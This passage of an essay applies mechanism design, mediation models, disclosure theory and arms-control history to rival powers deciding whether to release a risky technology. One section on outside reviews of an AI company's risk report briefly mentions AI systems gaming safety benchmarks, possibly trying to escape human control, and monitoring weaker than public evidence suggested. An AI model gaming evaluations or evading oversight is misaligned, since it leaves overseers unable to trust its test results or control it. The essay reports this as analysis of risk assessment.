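Sovereignty adds another difficulty, because a power that has used up its claims can opt out of some decisions and not others. Jackson and Sonnenschein let participants reject the whole package of decisions, but note that their result can fail if participants may opt out selectively. If the decisions arrive over many years, an impatient power will also use its claims early, which limits how many decisions the others can usefully link.

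### What a reputation can replace

Reputation links decisions more loosely. If being believed is worth 1 a year to B, and B discounts the future at 5 percent annually, its reputation is worth about 20. B will risk that for a lie worth 1,000, though not for one worth 1. It may even be honest for years so that the others believe its lie when the largest decision comes.

The others must also be able to detect the lie. Suppose B says each of ten similar releases has an 11 percent chance of an accident, but correctly believes the chance is 4 percent. The probability of no accidents is then 66 percent. It would be 31 percent even if B's stated figure were correct, so ten releases reveal little about whether B lied. After a hundred releases, the others could compare about four accidents with the eleven expected from B's figure. A record of that length could replace deposits when the powers forecast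 frequent events, such as equipment failures. It could also show whose analysts are most skilled, but it can't replace a penalty for lying about a release that happens only once.

### Buying and selling the risk

Another proposal is to use insurance markets to counter the unilateralist's curse. Suppose A must insure a test for $1 trillion before running it. One insurer puts the chance of an accident at 2 percent and charges about $20 billion, while a more cautious one puts it at 4 percent and would charge about $40 billion. A buys the cheaper policy, so the outcome depends on the most optimistic estimate, as it did with the twenty nations.

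Under the proposal, the cheaper insurer must also offer other traders a second trillion dollars of cover, split into one $10 billion slice for each percentage point of risk. The cautious insurer buys the two slices between 2 and 4 percent for $600 million. It expects them to pay $800 million, while the cheaper insurer, which is more optimistic, expects to pay out only $400 million. Such trades should move the price toward 3 percent. If A then had to pay the market price of about $30 billion, it would cancel a test worth only $25 billion to it. The trades would also move money from worse forecasters to better ones, not simply from optimists to pessimists.

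Critics of the plan point out that a side bet between two insurers doesn't by itself raise A's premium, so a rule would have to tie the premium to the market price. Unless the rules reserved some of the extra cover for competitors, the first insurer could also buy all of it, which would recreate ordinary insurance. An insurer that already can't pay for a disaster would owe even more after selling the extra cover, unless it put the money aside first.

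Traders who hold the contracts profit from an accident, so the market also gives them a reason to cause one. That may be a small worry among insurance companies, but B could buy cover on A's test and then sabotage the test. The proposer concedes that the scheme doesn't solve the problem that nobody would be left to collect after extinction. The proposal relies instead on ordinary insurance and bets about events that people will live to see, such as the outcome of a lawsuit.

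## Mediators who cannot enforce anything

A third party may be able to help rival powers even if it cannot hold deposits or collect penalties. A mediator can meet each power privately, hear its report and propose terms that any of them can refuse. Most research on such mediation concerns powers that might go to war over something they can divide, such as territory. In these models, what each power knows privately is usually its military strength or its costs of fighting, not the risk of a technology. But the models show precisely what changes when participants can walk out of a mechanism.

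### Leaving after seeing the terms

A sovereign state can reject a settlement at any stage. In *Mechanism Design Goes to War*, Fey and Ramsay (2008) therefore require settlements to meet a condition they call war consistency. Each state must prefer the proposed terms to fighting, given everything it has learned from the negotiations, including what the offer reveals about its rival.

Suppose two powers dispute a prize worth 100. Each is equally likely to be strong or weak, and knows only its own strength. A fight destroys 30, leaving 70. Equally matched powers get 35 each, while a strong power fighting a weak one takes all 70. A strong power that doesn't know its rival's strength expects 52.5 from a fight, so it would sign a binding contract that gave it 60. But if it is offered 60 only when its rival is weak, it can infer the weakness from the offer, and it will refuse and fight for 70.

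### Unknown costs and unknown strength

Fey and Ramsay find that the prospects for peace depend on what each side doesn't know about the other. In the 1930s, British officials were fairly well informed about German armaments but unsure how far Hitler would go. Before the 1973 Arab-Israeli War, Egypt and Syria had little doubt that Israel would defend itself but did not know how well its army would respond to a surprise attack on two fronts.

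When only the costs of war are uncertain, a mediator can guarantee peace without asking any questions. If both states know that one of them would win 60 percent of the time, a 60–40 division gives each what it would expect from a war, without the cost of fighting. Both accept, however high or low their costs are.

Fey and Ramsay prove that this kind of settlement must ignore the states' private information. If the costs of war may be as low as zero, any procedure that always keeps the peace must give a state the same settlement on average, whatever its costs. If states with lower costs got better terms, every state would claim to have low costs, because doing so would carry no risk of war.

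Strength is harder to deal with. A procedure that always keeps the peace must again treat strong and weak powers alike, but now it must also satisfy the strong ones. In the example, each strong power expects 52.5 from a fight, so a peaceful procedure would have to give both sides at least that much. That adds up to 105, and the prize is worth only 100, so no procedure can guarantee peace. If a fight destroyed at least a third of the prize, both sides would always accept a 50–50 division. More generally, Fey and Ramsay show that guaranteed peace is possible only when the combined costs of war exceed a threshold, which rises with the optimism of each side's strongest possible type.

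An outsider could guarantee peace in the example by adding 5 to the prize, though in other cases the subsidy may have to be nearly as large as the prize. Fey and Ramsay show that penalizing powers that claim to be strong never makes guaranteed peace possible where it was impossible before, because a strong power must still receive as much as it expects from fighting.

### Mediators who only carry messages

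A mediator who doesn't propose terms and has no independent information may achieve nothing. In *When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?*, Fey and Ramsay (2010) consider a state that makes a single offer, which its rival can accept or answer with war. Suppose they dispute a prize worth 100, and the first state would win a war 40 percent of the time and lose 10 by fighting. It thinks its rival is equally likely to lose 10 or 50 by fighting. It can demand 50, which the rival will certainly accept, or 90, which the rival will accept only if its loss from fighting would be 50. The larger demand brings an average of 60, including the cases that end in war, so the first state makes it despite the even chance of war.

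A rival with high costs gains by telling the mediator that its costs are low, because the demand then falls from 90 to 50. It has the same reason to lie to a mediator who will pass the information on as it has to lie to its opponent. If the mediator won't pass it on, the rival can safely be honest, but its honesty has no effect. A mediator who could set the terms would do better by proposing 40 for the first state and 60 for its rival, which both would accept.

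Mediators with their own sources of information are in a different position from those who only relay what the parties tell them. During a crisis between India and Pakistan in 1990, the American envoy Robert Gates shared findings from US intelligence and war games indicating that neither side would benefit from a war. Fey and Ramsay reanalyzed a data set of 688 disputes between states and found that mediators who only conveyed information, and had no outside source of it, had no significant effect on whether a dispute ended.

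### How a mediator can reward honesty about strength

*Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) develops an idea of the economist Roger Myerson to show that a mediator with no information of its own can reduce the risk of war when the private information is about strength. *Mediating Conflict in the Lab* (Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila, 2020) uses a simplified version, with the same numbers as the example above. Each power privately tells the mediator whether it is strong or weak. The mediator then follows a plan that both powers know.

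| Private reports | What the mediator does |
|---|---|
| Both weak | Proposes 50–50 |
| One strong, one weak | Proposes 70–30 five times in eight, and 50–50 otherwise |
| Both strong | Proposes 50–50 half the time, and quits otherwise |

If either power rejects a proposal, or the mediator quits, the powers fight.

The mediator quits to discourage weak powers from claiming to be strong. Suppose everyone else is honest and accepts the proposals. An honest weak power gets 50 if its rival is weak and an average of 37.5 if its rival is strong, or 43.75 overall. If it claims to be strong, it gets an average of 62.5 from a weak rival. Against a strong rival, it gets 50 half the time and nothing the other half, when the mediator quits, for an average of 25. That also comes to 43.75 overall, so the weak power gains nothing by lying. If the mediator never quit, lying would bring an average of 56.25,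 and every weak power would claim to be strong.

The mediator also has to stop strong powers from fighting weak rivals, and does this by concealing the weakness. A strong power that receives a 50–50 proposal cannot tell what its rival reported. Under the mediator's plan, there is a three-in-seven chance that the rival is weak and a fight would bring 70, and a four-in-seven chance that it is strong and a fight would bring 35. Fighting would bring 50 on average, the same as the proposal, so the strong power has no reason to refuse. A strong power that receives a 70–30 proposal knows that its rival is weak, but the proposal already gives it the 70 it could win by fighting.

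If both powers are honest and accept every proposal, they fight only when both are strong and the mediator quits. This happens one time in eight, so the chance of peace is 87.5 percent.

Without concealment, the mediator would have to propose 70–30 every time one power was strong and the other weak. That would increase a weak power's temptation to lie, and the mediator would have to quit four times in five when both powers claimed to be strong. Peace would then prevail only 80 percent of the time. The formulas in Hörner and colleagues give the same figure for the best honest outcome when the powers talk directly, because a power that admits weakness to its rival cannot hide it afterwards.

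### Why the mediator does as well as an arbitrator

An arbitrator, unlike a mediator, can enforce a settlement once both powers have agreed to arbitration. When one power is strong and the other weak, the best arbitrator always gives the strong power 62.5 and the weak one 37.5. A mediator cannot propose that division, because the strong power would realize that its rival was weak and fight for 70. But the mediator's mixture of 70–30 and 50–50 proposals also gives the strong power 62.5 on average. Both types of power therefore expect the same result as under arbitration, so they have the same reasons to be honest, and peace is equally likely. The mediator cannot do better than the arbitrator, because the arbitrator faces fewer constraints.

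Hörner and colleagues prove that this equivalence holds throughout their model. The arbitrator has less power than the word may suggest, because it cannot force anyone to take part. An authority that could would impose a 50–50 division every time and need no reports.

The result also requires the mediator to keep a promise to quit. When the mediator in the example leaves, each power can infer that the other is strong. Both would prefer a 50–50 division to the 35 they would get from fighting, so they have reason to keep talking. If weak powers expect talks to continue, the threat to quit no longer deters them from lying. *Mediation and Peace* concludes that a mediator who cannot commit to quitting may do no better than direct talks. *Domestic Constraints in Crisis Bargaining* (2021) makes the related point that a mediator determined to rule out war cannot punish leaders for what they say by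 letting them fight. Professional mediators may find it easier to keep a promise to quit, because they have reputations to protect.

The reports must also stay secret. If a strong power can bribe the mediator's staff or intercept their messages, it will learn when its rival is weak and reject the 50–50 proposal. A neutral party should make the proposals, because a power that makes its own offer may reveal what it knows. *Peace Through Side Payments* (2021) finds that peace is much more fragile when one of the parties offers or requests a payment than when a neutral mediator makes the proposal.

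Finally, concealment helps only when strong powers are neither too common nor too rare. If a fight destroys 30 percent of the prize, the chance that a power is strong must be between 40 and about 57 percent. When strong powers are more common than that, they are all wary enough of one another to accept 50–50. When they are less common, a strong power offered 50–50 would be too confident of facing a weak rival to accept. If only a third of powers are strong, under the best plan the mediator quits whenever both claim strength and a quarter of the time when only one does. The result is peace 78 percent of the time, less often than when half are strong, because a weak power has more to gain by bluffing when its rival is probably weak.

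### Testing the mediator in a laboratory

Casella and colleagues tested the scheme with 144 participants, mostly students at Columbia University and Barnard College, in twelve sessions of twelve. Each player had a 50 percent chance of being strong in half the sessions and a one-in-three chance in the other half. In every round, a computer paired the players at random, and each pair bargained over 100 points.

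Each group played under three arrangements. In direct talks, players sent each other messages about their strength and then made demands. In computer mediation, they sent private messages to a program that followed the optimal plan. They could see this plan on a screen throughout. In human mediation, participants took turns as the mediator, who could propose anything. A human mediator earned 60 points for an accepted proposal, 40 for quitting and 20 for a rejected proposal.

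| | Direct talks | Human mediator | Computer mediator | Best case in theory, computer mediator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Half of players strong** | | | | |
| Weak players who admitted it | 31% | 38% | 57% | 100% |
| Peace | 57% | 50% | 55% | 87.5% |
| **A third of players strong** | | | | |
| Weak players who admitted it | 30% | 49% | 64% | 100% |
| Peace | 49% | 40% | 46% | 78% |

Weak players were about twice as likely to admit their weakness to the computer as to their opponents, as the theory predicts. But computer mediation produced no more peace than direct talks, and human mediation produced slightly less. Human mediators were reluctant to carry out the threat to quit, which the scheme needs in order to work. When half the players were strong, human mediators quit only 36 percent of the time after both players claimed to be strong, compared with 50 percent under the optimal plan.

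Some of the fighting under computer mediation happened because weak players still claimed to be strong, which made the program quit more often. When half the players were strong, those who had honestly reported their strength rejected over a third of the 50–50 proposals they received.

In *Mediated Talk*, Blume, Lai and Lim (2019) got a somewhat better result with a simpler game where only one side had private information. Mediation again made participants more honest, and it also raised their payoffs moderately.

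### Why a little lying undoes the scheme

The optimal plan has no margin for error. If everyone has been honest, a strong power that receives a 50–50 proposal is exactly indifferent between accepting and fighting. But suppose one in ten weak powers claims to be strong. The chance that the rival behind a 50–50 proposal is weak then rises from 42.9 to 43.7 percent, and the value of fighting rises from 50 to about 50.3. Every strong power now does better by rejecting any 50–50 proposal.

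A strong power also has reason to refuse a 50–50 split if it expects other strong powers to refuse. Its acceptance would then matter only when its rival is weak, and against a weak rival it would rather fight for 70. This is true even when everyone is honest, so the plan has a second equilibrium in which honest strong powers refuse every 50–50 proposal. In that equilibrium, peace holds only 56 percent of the time instead of 87.5 percent.

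Casella and colleagues prove that any amount of lying can cause this collapse whenever the plan relies on concealment. Their participants were more peaceful than the theory predicts for people who are not fully honest, since strong players accepted almost 60 percent of 50–50 proposals. The players' mistakes still led to a large increase in fighting, though individual losses were small. When half the players were strong, 93 percent of participants lost less than 5 percent of their best possible payoff when they were strong, and 64 percent did when they were weak.

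The plan for sessions in which a third of players were strong did not use concealment, and a few lies would not have made honest players reject its proposals. Even so, peace was much less common than the theoretical maximum. Many strong players claimed to be weak and then rejected what they were offered, perhaps because they wanted to decide for themselves when to fight. This lost them almost nothing, because they could expect 70 from a weak rival either way.

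Casella and colleagues suggest that a plan with some slack might work better. For example, the mediator could propose a 70–30 split to unequal powers three times in four, and quit 62 percent of the time after two claims of strength. In theory, this would keep the peace 84.5 percent of the time, only three points less than the optimal plan. Weak powers would strictly prefer honesty. Strong powers that expected other strong powers to accept a 50–50 split would still do best to accept it too, even if up to about a quarter of weak powers lied. In the experiment, though, 43 percent of weak players did not admit to the computer that they were weak.

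### From military strength to risk estimates

The mediation models apply most directly to bargaining over how to share the benefits of a technology. Suppose two powers are negotiating a joint delay and will race each other if the talks fail. Each knows more about its own progress than its rival does, and each can demand a larger share by claiming to be further ahead. A mediator could collect these claims privately and not tell the leader how far behind its rival is. *Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation* (2026) gives another reason to be careful about what each side learns. In its model, a small improvement in one side's information makes peace more likely if the two sides start out equally well informed, but can make it less likely if one starts out better informed.

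The powers may also be unsure what an agreement would be worth to them. *Shuttle Diplomacy* (Gottardi and Mezzetti, 2024) models a mediator who goes back and forth between the parties, helping each one gradually learn what a settlement is worth to it. This procedure always leads to an efficient settlement, which a single round of mediation cannot guarantee.

Estimates of risk differ from the information that powers hide in the models of war, where half the prize is worth 50 to a power whatever its rival is hiding. If A has found a flaw in its technology, a release is worth less to B and C as well. A mediator may help to keep the peace by concealing A's weakness, but concealing the flaw may lead B and C to accept a dangerous release. The powers also cannot divide a yes-or-no decision on a release as they would divide territory, though they could bargain over the length of a delay or the safeguards.

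The mediator's threat to quit may even discourage honest reports. In the models of war, the threat works because a weak power has more to fear from a fight than a strong one does, so it most deters weak powers that would pretend to be strong. With risk estimates, the power that sincerely believes the danger is high has the most to fear from a breakdown.

Suppose B would lose 1 unit of payoff from reduced influence if A released the technology, and 100 units from a catastrophe. If B reports a low risk, the powers allow a release with joint safeguards that halve the danger. If B reports a high risk, they agree to a ban, but the mediator quits 58 percent of the time and A then releases the technology without the safeguards.

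| B's true estimate | Expected loss if B reports low | Expected loss if B reports high | B's best report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 3.0 | 2.9 | High |
| 8% | 5.0 | 5.2 | Low |

If the mediator quits less than about 56 percent of the time, B reports a high risk whether it is more or less worried. If the mediator quits more than 60 percent of the time, B reports a low risk in both cases. Between those rates, B reports a high risk when it is less worried and a low risk when it is more worried, so no rate of quitting makes B honest. A threat to quit also does little to stop A from understating the risk, because A may be content to release the technology alone.

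Where the threat does work, honesty requires a real chance that the talks fail. Under the optimal plan in the example, the talks break down one time in eight overall, and half the time when both powers are strong. If a breakdown leads to a race with a 5 percent chance of catastrophe, each negotiation carries about a 0.6 percent chance of catastrophe even when everyone follows the plan. The mediator would also have to walk away knowing that both powers would accept an equal division.

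The powers could instead agree on a fixed delay that they all prefer to a race. This would require neither honest reports nor a threat to quit. Fey and Ramsay's threshold suggests that such an agreement becomes easier to find as the cost of failure rises. But A must believe that failure would be costly, and it thinks the risk is only 2 percent. The delay would also be the same length whether the powers' secret tests were reassuring or alarming.

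## Asking for evidence instead of estimates

Even a mediator who hears a power's estimate in confidence learns only what that power chose to report. A power can instead show its evidence, such as test records or measurements that outsiders can repeat. It can still hide bad results, but if it cannot forge good ones, its rivals can draw conclusions from what it leaves out.

### Why silence can count as bad news

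The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each set out this argument in 1981, using the case of sellers who know the quality of their goods. In the three-power example, suppose A's secret tests put the risk at a whole number from 1 to 8 percent, and C considers all eight results equally likely. A can publish the result or withhold it. C imposes stricter restrictions when its risk estimate is higher, and A wants the loosest restrictions possible.

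If A never published anything, C would estimate the risk at 4.5 percent. A would then gain by publishing any result from 1 to 4. C would therefore take silence to mean a result from 5 to 8 and raise its estimate to 6.5, so A would gain by publishing a 5 or a 6 too. Silence would then mean a 7 or an 8, so A would publish a 7. In the end, A stays silent only about an 8, so C can infer the result even from silence. Economists call this process unraveling, and it requires neither payments nor an observed accident.

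The argument is weaker when C can only allow or forbid a release. Under a 5 percent bar, an estimate of 4.5 percent is low enough for a release, so if C expects A to publish nothing, A gets its release whatever the tests found. In a second equilibrium, A publishes every result up to 5 percent, and C forbids the release if A publishes nothing. The powers can aim for this equilibrium by agreeing beforehand to forbid any release without evidence. C then makes the right decision every time, although it never learns whether a result A withheld was 6 percent or 8.

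C could be less suspicious if B had the same evidence as A, because B wants a ban and would publish any result that A preferred to hide. But B has not seen A's tests.

### How secrecy stops the unraveling

C must know that A has evidence to withhold. Suppose the powers have made no agreement about silence, and C thinks there is a 70 percent chance that A never ran the tests. Even if C assumes that A would hide any result above 5 percent, silence leaves C's estimate at about 4.8 percent, so C allows the release and A can conceal a result of 8 percent. Ronald Dye analyzed this problem in 1985 for company managers whose shareholders don't know what the managers have learned. The problem is worse among states, which often conceal that a program exists.

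Disclosure must also do little harm to the power that discloses. Suppose C again adjusts its restrictions by degrees, and publishing the tests would hurt A as much as a two-point rise in C's estimate. A can then do best by staying silent whenever its tests show a risk from 5 to 8 percent. C responds to silence by estimating 6.5 percent, so publishing a result of 5 would lower C's estimate by only 1.5 points, which is too little to make up for the harm. A leading power may even lose more by revealing good news than bad news, if its best evidence of safety comes from methods its rivals could copy. In Fearon's account, Japan had a similar difficulty in 1904, because proof of its strength might have exposed its plans.

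A can also mislead C with genuine evidence. If a dangerous technology has a 20 percent chance of passing each independent test, it has an 89 percent chance of passing at least one of ten. A can then publish only the passes. C can guard against this only if it knows how many tests A ran, so the powers would have to register tests before running them, or run them together.

People also tend to trust silence too much. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports a laboratory experiment in which one participant could reveal or withhold a number and another had to guess it. Participants usually revealed favorable numbers and withheld unfavorable ones, but the guessers were not suspicious enough when a number was withheld. Governments have professional analysts whose job is to be suspicious, but those analysts must still distinguish a rival that is hiding a danger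 from one that keeps everything secret.

### Measuring nuclear tests together

The United States and the Soviet Union once settled a dispute of this kind by measuring each other's explosions. In the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, they agreed not to test nuclear weapons underground with yields above 150 kilotons. American analysts estimated Soviet yields from seismic waves, using a formula of the form

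magnitude = a + b log₁₀(yield).

They knew the yields of American tests in Nevada, so they could fit the formula there. But the hot rock deep beneath Nevada absorbs more of the waves than the older, colder rock beneath the main Soviet site near Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, so the same explosion produces a higher magnitude at the Soviet site. With a typical b of 0.75, an uncorrected difference of 0.35 magnitude units would make a 150-kiloton Soviet test look like one of about 440 kilotons.

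From 1984, the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations of the limit on the size of nuclear tests. Many seismologists thought the administration corrected too little for geology and so overestimated the size of the Soviet tests. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress, concluded in *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988) that the tests were consistent with the limit. Soviet denials could not settle the matter. The administration also had an interest in the outcome, because it opposed a complete test ban and doubts about verification supported its case.

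Some evidence came from private scientists. In 1986, the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, arranged with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up seismic stations near Semipalatinsk. Scientists used the stations to measure how efficiently the local rock carried seismic waves, but the Soviet government required them to switch the stations off during its weapons tests.

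In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, the two governments went further and let each other's scientists measure a nuclear explosion on site. The first explosion took place in Nevada on August 17 and the second near Semipalatinsk on September 14. The American team lowered a cable into a hole near the bomb. The spreading shock wave crushed the cable, and the team calculated the yield from how fast the cable shortened. Seismic stations recorded the same explosions, so each side could compare the on-site figure with the distant signal. Sykes and Ekström made that comparison for the Soviet explosion in a 1989 paper and found that the two methods agreed well. The powers signed new verification rules in June 1990, and the treaty came into force that December.

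The experiment improved the formula that analysts applied to their old recordings of the disputed tests, without measuring any of those tests itself. This was enough because the yield of a past explosion is a physical fact that leaves traces far away. A cable so close to a bomb could also pick up information about its design, so the rules agreed in 1990 provided for equipment to prevent this. Rival powers could copy the approach by running one agreed safety test on a system from each side. They would learn how to interpret the test, but no instrument measures the chance of a catastrophe as directly as the cable measured kilotons.

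### Projections that governments made for themselves

The European Union's emissions trading system began in 2005 with much weaker evidence. Power stations and factories needed one allowance for every tonne of carbon dioxide they emitted, and each national government proposed how many allowances its industry would receive for 2005 to 2007. The governments based these totals largely on projections of future emissions. A high projection meant more free allowances for a country's companies, and nobody penalized a government whose projection was wrong. The European Commission could reject a plan, and it made several governments reduce their totals. But it had no verified emissions records for individual plants to check the plans against.

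The first such records came out in spring 2006, and within weeks the price of an allowance fell from about €30 to less than half that.

| Year | Allowances issued | Verified emissions | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | About 2.10 billion | About 2.01 billion tonnes | 4% |
| 2006 | About 2.07 billion | About 2.04 billion tonnes | 2% |

A surplus could come from inflated projections or from companies cutting their emissions because allowances were expensive. *Over-Allocation or Abatement?* (Ellerman and Buchner, 2008) found signs of both. *Abatement and Allocation in the Pilot Phase of the EU ETS* (Anderson and Di Maria, 2011) used earlier industrial data to estimate what each country would have emitted without the system. Over the three years, it found about 280 million excess allowances and 247 million tonnes of emissions cuts. It also found 73 million tonnes of extra emissions in some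 places, possibly because companies expected higher emissions to earn them more allowances later.

These figures depend on an estimate of what would have happened without the system, which nobody can observe. They also don't show whether a government exaggerated or made an honest mistake. Governments relied on data from companies with a stake in the result. Still, the national differences suggest that policy mattered. In 2005, Poland issued about a sixth more allowances than its plants needed, while the United Kingdom issued about 15 percent fewer.

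Once the Commission had a year of verified emissions data, it used the data to assess governments' plans for 2008 to 2012 and cut their proposed totals by about a tenth. Poland and Estonia sued, and in 2009 an EU court ruled that the Commission had exceeded its powers by replacing the governments' figures with ones from its own method. Even in a union with courts and binding laws, governments could still dispute the Commission's right to act on better evidence.

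### When disclosure speeds up a race

Yields and emissions reveal fairly little about how to build a better bomb or power station, but evidence about the dangers of a new technology may also reveal how far its owner has got in developing it. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* models what happens when states learn about each other's progress.

Two states each have a research capability x, drawn at random from between 0 and μ, with all values equally likely. Each chooses a level of safety s from 0 to 1. Safety slows a state down, leaving it with a performance of k = x − s, and state 1 wins the race with probability

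e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂)).

The parameter m measures how strongly performance determines who wins the race. At zero, the winner is random, and at very high values, a state that performs even slightly better almost always wins. The winner then uses the technology, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A state's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − η if its rival wins safely, so a higher η means greater enmity.

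In the most decisive races, the safety level the leader chooses depends on what it knows about its rival's capability. If both capabilities are public, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by η, or 1 if that is lower. If each state knows only its own capability, the paper's general formula reduces to x/(1 + η), again with a maximum of 1. The table applies these formulas with η at 0.9 and μ at 2.

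| Capabilities of the two states | Chance of disaster, capabilities secret | Chance of disaster, capabilities public |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 and 0.5 | 21% | 0% |
| 1.0 and 0.9 | 47% | 89% |
| Average over all possible pairs | 30% | 38% |

Disclosure makes the first race safe because the laggard has no hope of winning and the leader can be careful without risking its lead. In the second, both states learn that giving up a little safety could decide the race. Disclosure does so much harm in close races that it is more dangerous on average, but this changes when luck plays a larger part. For η at 0.9 and μ at 1.44, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is the more dangerous kind only when m is above about 6. Below that, a close rival gains less by cutting corners, and the greater danger comes from weak states that take risks because they don't know how strong their opponent is.

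Another awkward result of the model is that states that know neither their own capability nor a rival's are always at least as safe as states that know only their own. Greater enmity makes states less careful in all three cases. So does the possibility that the loser's tests also cause disasters, because each state then benefits less from its own caution.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the argument with the Cold War. In 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages" but offered no proof. The United States believed it was behind and built faster. By 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4, and the researchers suggest that credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented the buildup. Sputnik, the first satellite, was a real demonstration by a close rival, and the United States launched its own satellite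 within four months. These cases fit the model but don't test it, because the researchers picked them as illustrations. The satellite race also carried little risk of global disaster.

In the model, states receive their information and never choose whether to reveal it. Real powers would have to choose before knowing whether they are nearly level. They could ask a mediator to compare their evidence privately and publish it only if one power is far ahead. But if the mediator published nothing, both would infer that they were nearly level, and the race would speed up anyway. To prevent that inference, the mediator would also have to publish nothing in some cases where one power is far ahead, which would leave some weak states racing needlessly.

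### Outside reviews of an AI company's risk report

AI companies already face a version of this problem when they assess their own products. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes that the company had called this risk very low in February. Admitting that risk has risen goes against a company's commercial interest, which makes the admission easier to believe, but a rating of "low" still lets the company carry on.

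The argument relies partly on a claim that severe, widespread misalignment is very unlikely to have gone undetected. No single test record could prove that. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the argument on behalf of METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They saw Anthropic's internal version of the report but had no wider access to the company's data. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it but did neither, and its comments led to only minor changes.

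The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They considered the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and they doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A reader of the public report could therefore have formed too favorable a view even if Anthropic had said nothing false.

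METR got much more access for a second assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redacted information was confidential and could help other developers move faster. Racing states face the same risk when they disclose information to each other. METR was free to reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in use in July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's threshold for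 an early warning.

Greater access gave the evaluators better evidence, but the public had to take more of it on trust. Rival powers that used an inspector this way would all have to trust the inspector instead of one another's figures. Competing companies have managed this on a small scale. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot study for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The report says that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it identifies. However, those companies volunteered, and none was showing military secrets to an enemy.

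Inspectors also need specific claims to check, and *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) points out that AI companies do not yet make standardized claims about risk that outsiders could cleanly verify or refute. Researchers have no settled method for measuring whether a powerful system would try to escape human control, and a system may do well on a safety benchmark because its training taught it to game the benchmark. Even with full access to the records, reviewers would still disagree about what they mean.

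### What AI safety institutes might share

Several governments have set up institutes to test advanced AI, and in 2024 ten of them, including the European Union but not China, formed an international network. At its first meeting, the members committed to share research findings, the results of domestic evaluations, ways of interpreting tests, and technical tools, all "as appropriate". Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, proposes how the British and American institutes could decide what is appropriate, weighing the benefits of sharing against the risks that companies might lose trust in the institutes and that a leak might help competitors or criminals.

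| Proposed treatment | Information |
|---|---|
| Share by default | Standards for evaluations and risk management, definitions of AI incidents, testing software, lessons from running an institute |
| Decide case by case | Risk estimates and capability forecasts, early safety research, detailed test methods, test results shared after a model's release |
| Withhold from the network for now | Test results before release, access to unreleased models, reports of cyberattacks on companies, model weights and other trade secrets |

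Thurnherr puts risk estimates in the middle group because an estimate that a model would be useful for some kind of attack could encourage criminals to steal the model. Thurnherr puts pre-release test results, which the three powers would need most, in the group to withhold, even though the network consists largely of friendly governments. Some of this information might still go to individual trusted allies.

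The standards at the top of the table are easier to share because they reveal little about any particular system. If rival powers adopted the same tests, C would at least know what a published result meant. C would still need someone to watch A run the tests and confirm that A tested the system it planned to release.

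## Why existential stakes break these methods

Even with shared test results, the powers must estimate the chance that a release ends in catastrophe. Scoring rules, wagers and deposits all use money to keep those estimates honest, and they assume that a payment is worth as much to a power after a catastrophe as without one. That assumption fails if the catastrophe destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects.

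### A reward is worth little to the dead

Suppose a power believes the risk of a catastrophe is p, and a payment after one is worth k times as much to it as the same payment if all goes well. A report of q earns a score of S₁(q) after a catastrophe and S₀(q) otherwise, so the power's expected reward is

kpS₁(q) + (1 − p)S₀(q).

Dividing this by kp + 1 − p does not change which report is best, and it turns the two weights into probabilities that add up to 1. The result is the expected score of an ordinary forecaster who believes the risk is

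kp/(kp + 1 − p).

Under any strictly proper rule, that forecaster does best by reporting this figure, so the power does too. If the power believes the risk is 10 percent and k is 0.1, it reports about 1.1 percent. If k is zero, it reports zero. Raising β does not help, because larger payments are still worth only k times as much after a catastrophe as they would be without one.

Suppose A, B and C believe the risk is 4, 8 and 6 percent, twice their estimates in the original example. None of them has a stake in the decision, and the bar is still 5 percent.

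| Value of a payment after a catastrophe (k) | A reports | B reports | C reports | Average | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 8% | 6% | 6% | Forbid |
| 0.5 | 2.0% | 4.2% | 3.1% | 3.1% | Allow |
| 0.1 | 0.4% | 0.9% | 0.6% | 0.6% | Allow |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | Allow |

A disaster that people survive can have the opposite effect, because survivors may badly need money to rebuild. If k is 3 and B believes the risk is 4 percent, B does best to report about 11 percent, which it might also report if it were exaggerating to get a ban.

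Market prices have a similar survivorship bias. Suppose a contract pays $1 if there is a serious accident, traders put the chance of one at 6 percent, and half of all such accidents would kill everyone. Traders care only about outcomes in which they live to spend the money, so they will pay 3.1 cents. A contract on extinction itself would trade near zero however likely traders thought extinction was. Prices also overstate the chance of events that make survival more likely. If an arms agreement has an even chance of success and would cut the risk of extinction from 10 percent to 2, a contract on the agreement should trade at about 52 cents instead of 50.

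### Why bets need not reveal beliefs

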